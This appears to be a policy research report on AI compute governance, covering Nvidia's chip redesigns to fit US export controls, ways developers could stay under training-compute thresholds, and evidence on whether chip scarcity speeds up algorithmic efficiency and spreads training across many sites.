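Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it could both perform at least 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives the first threshold, and ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the second. Link speed matters because the chips in a training cluster constantly share their results.

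Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reports that Chinese computer sellers were advertising a chip called the A800 a month after the rule came out, and that Nvidia confirmed it was offering the chip. The A800 appeared to be an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. Nvidia said the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. The company also made the H800, a version of its newer H100 with links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s.

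The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a chip with slow enough links faced no limit on arithmetic. The H800 could do about as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, more than three times the limit. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, but this was a small loss. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that AI rarely uses 64-bit operations, and that Nvidia has cut back on them in its best unrestricted chips too.

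The slower links caused some trouble for the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on H800s. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), its engineers avoided one common way of dividing a model between chips because it needs fast links. They also put eight network cards in each server to make up for some of the lost speed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (about 15 per cent) were used only to move data, although a cluster of H100s would probably have needed some units for this too.

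### The H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the test a year later. The National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023) explains that the new rule dropped the link-speed condition, so slow links no longer exempted a fast chip. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) credits the bureau for quickly recognising that its first thresholds were imperfect.

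The Bureau now measured arithmetic by total processing performance (TPP), the same speed-times-bits figure that the November 2026 rule uses. Chips can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so their TPP is the same at either precision. The old limit of 600 trillion 8-bit operations is a TPP of 4,800.

The Bureau also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise a manufacturer could have sold a larger number of smaller chips. A quarter of an H100, for instance, would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is below 4,800, but the same density as the whole chip, about 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set these lines for data-centre chips going to China:

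| Requirement | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, normally refused | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence, normally refused | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 25 days' notice | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 25 days' notice | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |
| None (Nvidia's H20) | 2,368 | 2.9 |

The notice requirement covered chips just below the main limits, and gave officials 25 days to decide whether a sale also needed a licence. Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid the notice requirement too. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 per cent below the requirement's threshold.

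Nvidia cut back the H20 far more than the H800. Its TPP is about 15 per cent of the H100's, and it has 41 per cent fewer processing units, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*. But it kept fast memory and the full 900 GB/s links. The rule had never limited memory speed and no longer limited link speed. Inference usually depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent* found that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models.

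In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that still allowed AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (quoted in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*). The government took sixteen months to control the H20. From 9 April 2025, Nvidia needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, according to a securities filing by NVIDIA (2025). This brought link speed back into the test eighteen months after the Bureau had dropped it. Quarterly results from NVIDIA (2025) show H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the three months to 27 April, and a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

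That August the government let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports. But Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and of another reduced chip, the RTX 6000D, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Nvidia did not have to slow the H200 down, although its TPP is almost ten times the 1,600 threshold.

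The rules almost certainly caused these designs. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China while selling the full versions elsewhere, and each reduced chip fell just below the limit on whichever specification the rules restricted at the time. AMD, its main American competitor, also adjusted chips for China.

### Openly sold, but with fewer records

Firms sold and used the redesigned chips openly. Sellers advertised them, Nvidia reported its H20 sales to investors, and DeepSeek's engineers published detailed accounts of how they had used the H800. American officials could see what was on sale and roughly how much of it China was buying.

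Officials knew less about who bought the redesigned chips, because exporters don't have to file an application naming the user when a chip needs no licence. An exporter who wants to sell H200s to China under the January 2026 rule, by contrast, has to list remote users in several countries. Officials had no such records for AI chips before October 2022 either, so the redesigns let Nvidia avoid new monitoring but didn't remove any that already existed.

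This differs from what the iron law of prohibition predicts. The legal chips became weaker on the measure the rule limited and stayed strong on the others. Stronger chips did reach China, but smugglers supplied them.

### Bunching below a training threshold

Just as the H20 was designed to stay under the chip limits, a developer could stop training a model at, say, 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A single model of that size wouldn't show that its developer was avoiding the threshold, since training could have ended there for other reasons. But if many developers did this, a chart of models by training compute would have a hump just below the threshold and a dip just above it. Economists who study taxes call this pattern bunching. It appears in reported incomes around the level where a tax starts, because some people report slightly less than that amount.

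If developers size training runs to stay under the limits, a chart of runs by compute should show a hump just below 10^25 FLOP, but only after December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on that figure. The 10^26 FLOP threshold would be an even better test because it applied in the United States from October 2023 until January 2025, and California brought it back in January 2026. Any hump below that threshold should have faded and then returned.

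Epoch AI's public database, which records or estimates the training compute of hundreds of models, is the obvious place to look for models bunched just below a compute limit. No published study seems to have found such bunching, but no one seems to have ruled it out either. The database probably has too few models near the limit to tell. Suppose it held 40 models between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About four would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and another four between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25. If half of the developers just above a 10^25 limit cut their training runs to get below it, the split would become six and two. Chance alone would put at least six of the eight below the limit about one time in seven.

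That calculation also assumes the figures are exact. Many companies no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. A twofold error would move a model all the way across both groups.

Developers often have reasons other than avoiding regulation for training models below the EU's compute threshold. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But Meta had already used that size for Llama 2 in July 2023, before the EU had settled on a threshold. It also released a larger Llama 3.1 model, which it reported took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the threshold, but its developer was short of chips.

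A better reason to expect little bunching of models just below a training threshold is that crossing it only requires the developer to do some tests and paperwork. Nvidia, by contrast, could lose billions of dollars in sales if a chip exceeds the export limits.

### Ability that the training total misses

A developer can also stay under a threshold by improving a model's performance in ways that training compute doesn't measure. For example, it can let the model reason for longer before answering, as Dean Ball noted of OpenAI's o1 models. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes 10^14 FLOP. If the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, the answer takes about a hundred times as much compute, but the training compute stays the same.

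An export control on chips would still restrict heavy use of long reasoning. Ten million such answers a day would need about 2,900 H200s running at 40 per cent of their top speed. The spread of long reasoning also makes the H20 look more useful to China than it did in 2023, because the chip was strong at this kind of work.

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a 200-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The large model then generates a trillion tokens of examples (4 × 10^23 FLOP), and the company trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them (1.2 × 10^23 FLOP). Even if regulators count both generating the examples and training on them, the small model's total is about a twentieth of the EU threshold. It may be much better than other models trained with that much compute.

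The large model remains above the threshold, so a regulator that monitors its developer should know where the small model's abilities came from. That is less likely if a different company, perhaps in another country, did the distilling. The RAISE Act, a bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025, addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million.

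Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for some purpose, raises a similar problem when one company modifies another's model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have created a separate category for models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning takes far less than that, so a modified model can gain a dangerous ability without anyone taking on new duties.

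All three techniques are older than the first compute threshold, which came in October 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised distillation in 2015 as a way to make models cheaper to run, and fine-tuning was common by 2018. Researchers at Google showed in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning. These techniques weaken a training threshold, but developers have kept using them because they save money or give better answers, so their spread is weak evidence that anyone is avoiding regulation.

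### Splitting a training run

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone with $27,000 who wants to avoid a report might make three deposits of $9,000, which is called structuring. Structuring is a crime even if the money is honestly earned, and banks must add up the deposits a customer makes in one day.

Compute structuring applies the same method to training by splitting a run into parts that each stay under the limit. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes a version in which the parts run at the same time on different cloud providers' machines. If providers had to report any customer who used more than 10^26 FLOP, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP split equally among four providers would go unreported, because each would see only 7.5 × 10^25.

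Splitting a run works only against rules that depend on what a provider can see. The EU and California count all the compute that goes into a model, wherever the developer uses it, and California's law expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that splits a run still has the same duties under both laws, though splitting could help a dishonest developer hide a violation.

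Kryś and colleagues suggest that providers could detect a split run from the amount of data that a group of chips exchanges with outside addresses, but they expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. The parts of a run also don't need to communicate often. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 were on several continents and synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A developer trying to avoid detection could make the intervals longer and less regular.

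Banks send their reports to a single federal office, which can add up deposits at different banks. Cloud providers generally have no such office to report to. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities, but in 2025 Kryś and colleagues still considered progress on such checks too slow. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, summarises the export rule of November 2026 as closer scrutiny of sales to data centres abroad. The rule does add up the capacity of linked sites, but it limits how much computing power a provider supplies, not the size of a training run.

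Kryś and colleagues don't know how likely anyone is to try compute structuring. A company that only wants to avoid a reporting duty has little reason to, since coordinating several providers could easily cost more than filing the report. The incentive would be much stronger under a cap on compute.

### Changing the lines

US officials have revised the limits on chips repeatedly. They rewrote the test in 2023, added memory bandwidth in 2025, relaxed the policy for H200-class chips in January 2026 and restricted large rentals that November. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) had noted press reports that updates would come at least once a year.

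The thresholds for models have changed less. The EU's is still 10^25 and California's is still 10^26, although the European Commission can amend the EU figure. The Commission's 2025 guidelines only clarified what counts towards the total. California's law requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

Regulators also have less information when they revise a threshold for models than when they revise one for chips. Nvidia published the H20's specifications, so officials could see which measures they had left out. But a developer whose general-purpose model stays below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify the Commission. The AI Act requires the developer to record how it trained the model and how much compute it used, unless the model is open-source, but the Commission's AI Office sees those records only if it asks for them.

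## Does scarce compute speed up algorithmic efficiency?

Critics of compute limits expect a shortage of chips to speed up the search for more efficient ways to train AI models. The effect depends on whether compute and research effort are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a laboratory that loses chips can compensate by putting more people to work on better methods. If they are complements, losing chips also slows the search, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

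### How shortages have affected invention

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. Around 2000, Daron Acemoglu added that people also have a reason to invent technologies that work with whichever input is plentiful, because the market for them is larger. This second effect tends to outweigh the first if the two inputs are close substitutes.

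Walker Hanlon tested these ideas in a 2015 article in *Econometrica*. Before the American Civil War, British mills got roughly three-quarters of their cotton from the southern United States. The war cut off most of that supply, so the mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to work. British textile technology had nothing to do with the outbreak of the war, so the change in supply comes close to an experiment. Hanlon found a surge of new machinery for preparing Indian cotton. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton then recovered to its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton had become relatively more abundant.

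British inventors thus responded to the shortage mainly by finding better ways to use the substitute, Indian cotton. By analogy, chip controls should encourage Chinese engineers to get more out of the H800 or Huawei's chips, as well as to train with fewer operations. But inventors didn't need American cotton to design machines for Indian cotton, whereas AI researchers do much of their research on the chips that the controls restrict.

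More recent evidence comes from China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports of goods with military uses. The government had planned to control 77 categories of product but dropped 18, so the paper could compare Chinese firms that had imported controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Research spending at the affected firms rose by 49 per cent relative to the others, and patent applications by 41 per cent. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, patent applications for related technologies more than quadrupled.

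This is good evidence that an export control can cause innovation in the country it targets. It doesn't show that the new products matched the American ones. The officials also chose which goods to drop partly based on military relevance, so the two groups of firms may have differed in other ways. A firm that can't import a component can still pay engineers to design one, which is easier than doing AI research without enough compute.

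### How well researchers can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this for AI by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. They set out to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

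Their two models gave opposite answers. The first assumes that research depends on the total compute available for experiments, and it gave an elasticity of 2.58. The second assumes that it depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gave an elasticity of about zero, which would make people and experiments perfect complements.

Suppose compute and researchers start out equally important and a limit cuts compute to a tenth. With an elasticity of 2.58, effective research effort falls to about 46 per cent of its earlier level, and the laboratory needs about two and a half times as many researchers to restore it. With an elasticity of zero, effort falls to 10 per cent and hiring doesn't help. So even the model that favours the critics implies that a shortage slows research at first, and can speed it up only if the laboratory more than makes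 up for the lost compute with extra people.

Even under the second model, a restricted laboratory could keep making progress, because the size of an experiment is defined relative to the laboratory's own training runs. If a limit cut research compute and training compute by the same factor, the laboratory could run as many of these experiments as before and go on improving methods for its own, smaller AI models.

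Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant, and that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

The answer strongly affects forecasts of AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from compute spent on experiments. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete. If human researchers also contribute to better algorithms, the time horizon's growth falls by about 45 per cent.

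### The arithmetic of catching up

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a laboratory that loses nine-tenths of its physical compute regains its old level of effective compute in log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. This holds even if the shortage does nothing to speed up its research.

A restricted laboratory would still be behind. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if an unrestricted rival benefits equally from the same methods. The rival is also likely to buy more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, the rival's hardware would grow about nineteenfold in 2.1 years, and if the restricted laboratory's didn't grow at all, the gap in effective compute would reach about 190-fold.

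Scarcity can close the compute gap only if it makes the restricted laboratory's efficiency improve faster than its rival's. If the restricted laboratory's efficiency grew fourfold a year and the rival's threefold, closing a tenfold gap would take eight years, even if neither side added hardware. At sixfold a year, it would take 3.3 years. Both figures assume that the rival can't copy the better methods, but it probably can if the restricted laboratory publishes them.

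Efficiency gains weaken a fixed compute threshold no matter who is ahead. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in 2.1 years.

### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, based on models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online review revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

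Other recent figures are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16 or about 60 times a year, depending on how the data are averaged. It gives an overall guess of 20 times, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI later settled on 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

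| Estimate | Gain per year | Time to make up a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 2.1 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60× | 7 months |

These estimates partly measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from text. MIRI's figures also reflect later stages, including the training that teaches a model to reason before it answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as ten times more pre-training would have given them.

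MIRI also measured how fast others catch up with an ability that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, partly because followers can learn from the leader's model. The usual count of a distilled model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance using about 3 per cent of the training compute. Counted this way, efficiency rose more than thirtyfold, but nobody could have trained DistilBERT before BERT existed.

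The data are also poor. So few training compute figures are public that a trend may depend on a handful of models. One trend in MIRI's analysis implied that algorithmic efficiency grew about 30,000-fold a year, which is implausible. Some developers train their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

The catch-up rate matters most to a regulator with a fixed threshold, because it determines how soon an ability first seen in a very large model appears in models below the threshold. A worldwide cap would probably slow this rate, since nobody could lawfully train the larger models that smaller ones learn from. Export controls don't have this effect, because American companies keep training larger models and Chinese developers can learn from those models' answers.

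### How much compute a new method takes to invent

If inventing efficient methods required huge clusters, limits on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that could undermine them. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

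About half of the innovations on this list needed no more than eight H100s, which is the basis for Scher's point. About half could also have been developed with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments that used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total on a single machine with eight older chips. One H200 running at 40 per cent of its top speed could repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some needed many chips for a short test. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states.

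However, the requirements are growing quickly. Excluding innovations that used almost no FLOP, the compute used for each innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and the hardware by a factor of 2.1, while the compute a dollar buys grew by a factor of only 1.3. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, so a cap near that level would start to matter. But researchers tend to use the chips they have, so part of this growth may reflect greater supply rather than greater need.

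Barnett's figures leave out some of the compute used to develop new methods. They rely on published papers, which describe the experiments that worked, so they exclude failed attempts and the later, larger tests that convinced developers to adopt a method. They also exclude secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and everything after pre-training. On the other hand, he notes that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of innovation. Critics predict the same thing, but his data can't test this because the innovations he lists were made when compute was plentiful.

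The list also gives every innovation equal weight, so the Transformer counts the same as a small change to how a model scales its internal numbers. Half of the innovations could therefore have accounted for far more or far less than half of the progress.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A method can take little compute to invent and still need a great deal to be useful. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help mostly in large models. It measures each by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

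They estimate from published results that the Transformer gave a gain of 20 to 50 times, and that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, gave 7 to 11 times. They class both as dependent on scale. The methods they class as independent of scale each gave less than a twofold gain. They then trained small models of two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the table, a gain below 1 means the method did worse than the baseline.

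| Change | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps the model's internal numbers in a steady range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way to use the chip's memory | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (a cheaper way to relate words to each other) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
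| Sparse attention (relates only some of the words) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip restrictions can't stop all progress, because scale-independent methods help even small developers. That is true, but the combined gain from these methods fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size, so they may not be fully independent of scale. The scale-dependent methods improved with size but never beat the baseline. The experiments used two small models and short training runs, so they can't show what happens at 10^25 FLOP.

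*Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where past gains came from by removing the main innovations from a small modern model, but could account for less than a tenfold gain. When they added other researchers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested themselves, the total was still below 100-fold.

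They found most of the rest by comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language before it, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. From their results, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolated to the typical large training run of 2023, the combined gain from all the changes is 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and its training data account for 88 per cent of that gain.

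By Epoch AI's figures, the Transformer's advantage shrinks to about two-fifths of its size with each tenfold cut in compute. If future innovations follow the same pattern, a developer with restricted compute would gain less from the same idea. It might also overlook good ideas, because their benefits would be small in the experiments it could run. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

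The extrapolation is bold, because their experiments stopped below 10^18 FLOP and they applied the results to training runs more than ten thousand times larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for this kind of scale dependence in the historical record and found it negligible, although Epoch AI now thinks the data were too sparse to detect it reliably. Epoch AI also credits better training data with much of the progress. A developer can improve its data by hiring experts to write and check examples, which takes money but few chips.

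Even if past gains did depend on scale, the same researchers might have found more methods that work well on small clusters if compute had been scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because developers were increasing compute so fast. This would be another example of induced innovation.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

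People who think scarce compute leads to more efficient algorithms usually cite DeepSeek. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Sanderson and colleagues rate as comparable or worse, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about eleven times as many.

Nearly all of that difference comes from how many parameters each model uses per token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, so Llama uses 10.9 times as many. The two models trained on about the same amount of text. Google researchers had shown in 2017, well before the export controls, that mixture-of-experts designs could work in large language models. Meta knew about these designs but chose a simpler one because it trains more reliably. DeepSeek improved the method considerably, but the comparison mostly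 reflects Meta's choice.

The hours aren't quite equivalent either. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which these chips handle twice as fast as the more usual 16-bit, but it lost some time to the H800's slow links between chips. It also finished five months later. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that delay would account for a factor of about 1.6.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, notes that the famous cost of $5.576 million, which works out at $2 per chip-hour, also excludes earlier research and experiments. The compute used for that work matters most here, because a laboratory might run an enormous number of experiments to find a method that lowers the cost of the final training run.

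A better comparison would be with an American model whose developer was trying to save compute. OpenAI, which faced no export controls, reported that its open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 2.1 million H100 hours to train. That is less than DeepSeek-V3 took, though OpenAI could draw on seven more months of published research, including DeepSeek's.

### Did the controls cause it?

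RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejected the view, held by Brookings among others, that the controls had made Chinese training methods more efficient. It pointed out that leading American companies also work constantly to get more out of a fixed compute budget. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, with GPT-3 from 2020. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a standard knowledge test, which implies that algorithmic efficiency at an unrestricted company rose by a factor of two to five each year.

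DeepSeek's efficiency can't be compared before and after the controls, because the company was founded in 2023, when they were already in force. Much of that efficiency came from techniques that others developed. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and even that share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

The clearest effect of the controls is the narrower one of leading DeepSeek's engineers to work around the H800's slow links, which they would have had less reason to do with H100s. This resembles what Hanlon found, since the engineers were learning to use the input they could get. Their other savings, such as storing less data while the model reads a long text, are useful to anyone.

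*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare China and the United States before and after the October 2022 export controls. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms connected with efficiency, such as model compression and lower training cost. After the export controls, the number of papers using these terms by authors in China rose relative to the number by authors in the United States.

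Their measure is the number of Chinese papers about efficiency minus the number of American ones, so it can rise just because China publishes more papers overall. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 papers a quarter, a tenth of them about efficiency. If China's output then doubles while America's grows by a fifth, and the share stays at a tenth, the difference goes from zero to 80 papers. China's output of AI research did grow quickly in these years. The series also starts in 2022, which leaves only three quarters to establish a trend before the controls, and ChatGPT's release weeks after the controls changed what researchers across the field worked on. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations and don't claim that the controls caused the shift.

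Lack of money is another reason to economise on compute. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, lacked compute because of limited capital as well as export controls. A start-up with little money would look for cheaper methods under any export policy. But DeepSeek belongs to a wealthy hedge fund, and its chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His complaint suggests that he did not see the shortage as an advantage in research.

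Some apparent efficiency gains may come from compute that outsiders haven't counted. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. If DeepSeek did so, its results depended partly on American compute. Smuggled or rented chips would also make a laboratory look more efficient than it is if outsiders left them out of their estimates of its compute.

Whatever caused it, this shift has so far happened in public. DeepSeek published its methods and its models' parameters, and Jin and colleagues found Chinese developers working more with open models after new American restrictions. They inferred the developers' country from the time of day, so this finding is rough. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about how Chinese laboratories save compute, including anyone who wants to train a capable model on a small, undeclared cluster.

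### Chinese models in late 2026

If scarce compute had made Chinese laboratories improve faster than American ones, the gap between them should have narrowed. It has narrowed on Arena, which scores models by comparing them with each other. The best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023, but that lead had almost disappeared by March 2026 (Fortune 2026, citing Stanford's AI Index). Epoch AI, which combines many tests, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, and that every frontier model in that period was American.

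A short lag is consistent with either side of the argument, because Chinese developers could be unusually efficient or could be using the usual advantages of a follower, who knows what is possible and can learn from the leader's models.

The strongest Chinese release that Taboga examined, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 of July 2026, doesn't look extremely economical. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1, and came third on a widely used index of AI ability, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. R1 had cost users less than a twentieth as much per token as OpenAI's closest model. K3 cost about half as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used many tokens to reach an answer, so running the full set of tests cost only 29 per cent less.

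K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared, producing 33 tokens a second against 69 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's researchers had come close to the frontier in training, but the company lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted to use the model, and soon after the release it temporarily stopped taking new subscribers.

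## Can training spread over many sites replace large data centres?

A developer that can't get enough chips in one place can try to train a model across many sites. Critics of compute limits expect restricted developers to do this, and a regulator who looks only for large data centres might miss them. Methods for dispersed training have improved quickly since 2023. But so far, the big companies that use these methods link sites that are each enormous, and the groups that pool smaller machines over the internet have trained only modest models.

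### Why training needs fast links

Developers speed up training by running many copies of a model at once, each on its own group of chips and each training on different text. After every batch of text, each group calculates an adjustment to the model's parameters. The groups exchange these adjustments, average them and apply the result to every copy, so the copies are identical again before the next batch. The chips update each other several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from the AI news site Transformer.

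Data centres have special high-speed networks for these exchanges, and an ordinary internet connection is far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days. The training run needed some 235,000 exchanges, so it would have lasted around 5,000 years.

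### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others, and then the sites compare how far their copies have moved. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later Google paper, gives the calculation, which amounts to this:

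average change = [(θ₁ − θ) + (θ₂ − θ) + … + (θ_M − θ)] / M

Here θ is the parameters all M sites had at the start of the round, and θ₁ is site 1's parameters H steps later. Every site goes back to θ, moves in the direction of the average change, and starts the next round from there. The move also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which produces a much better model than plain averaging.

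Suppose several sites train a model with 10 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange of updates involves 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link of one gigabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, 100 steps take 17,000 seconds, or nearly five hours, almost all of it spent waiting for exchanges to finish. If the sites instead exchange updates every 50 steps (H = 50), communication falls by a factor of 50 and the same 100 steps take 22 minutes. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments went as far as H = 500 with only a small loss of quality.

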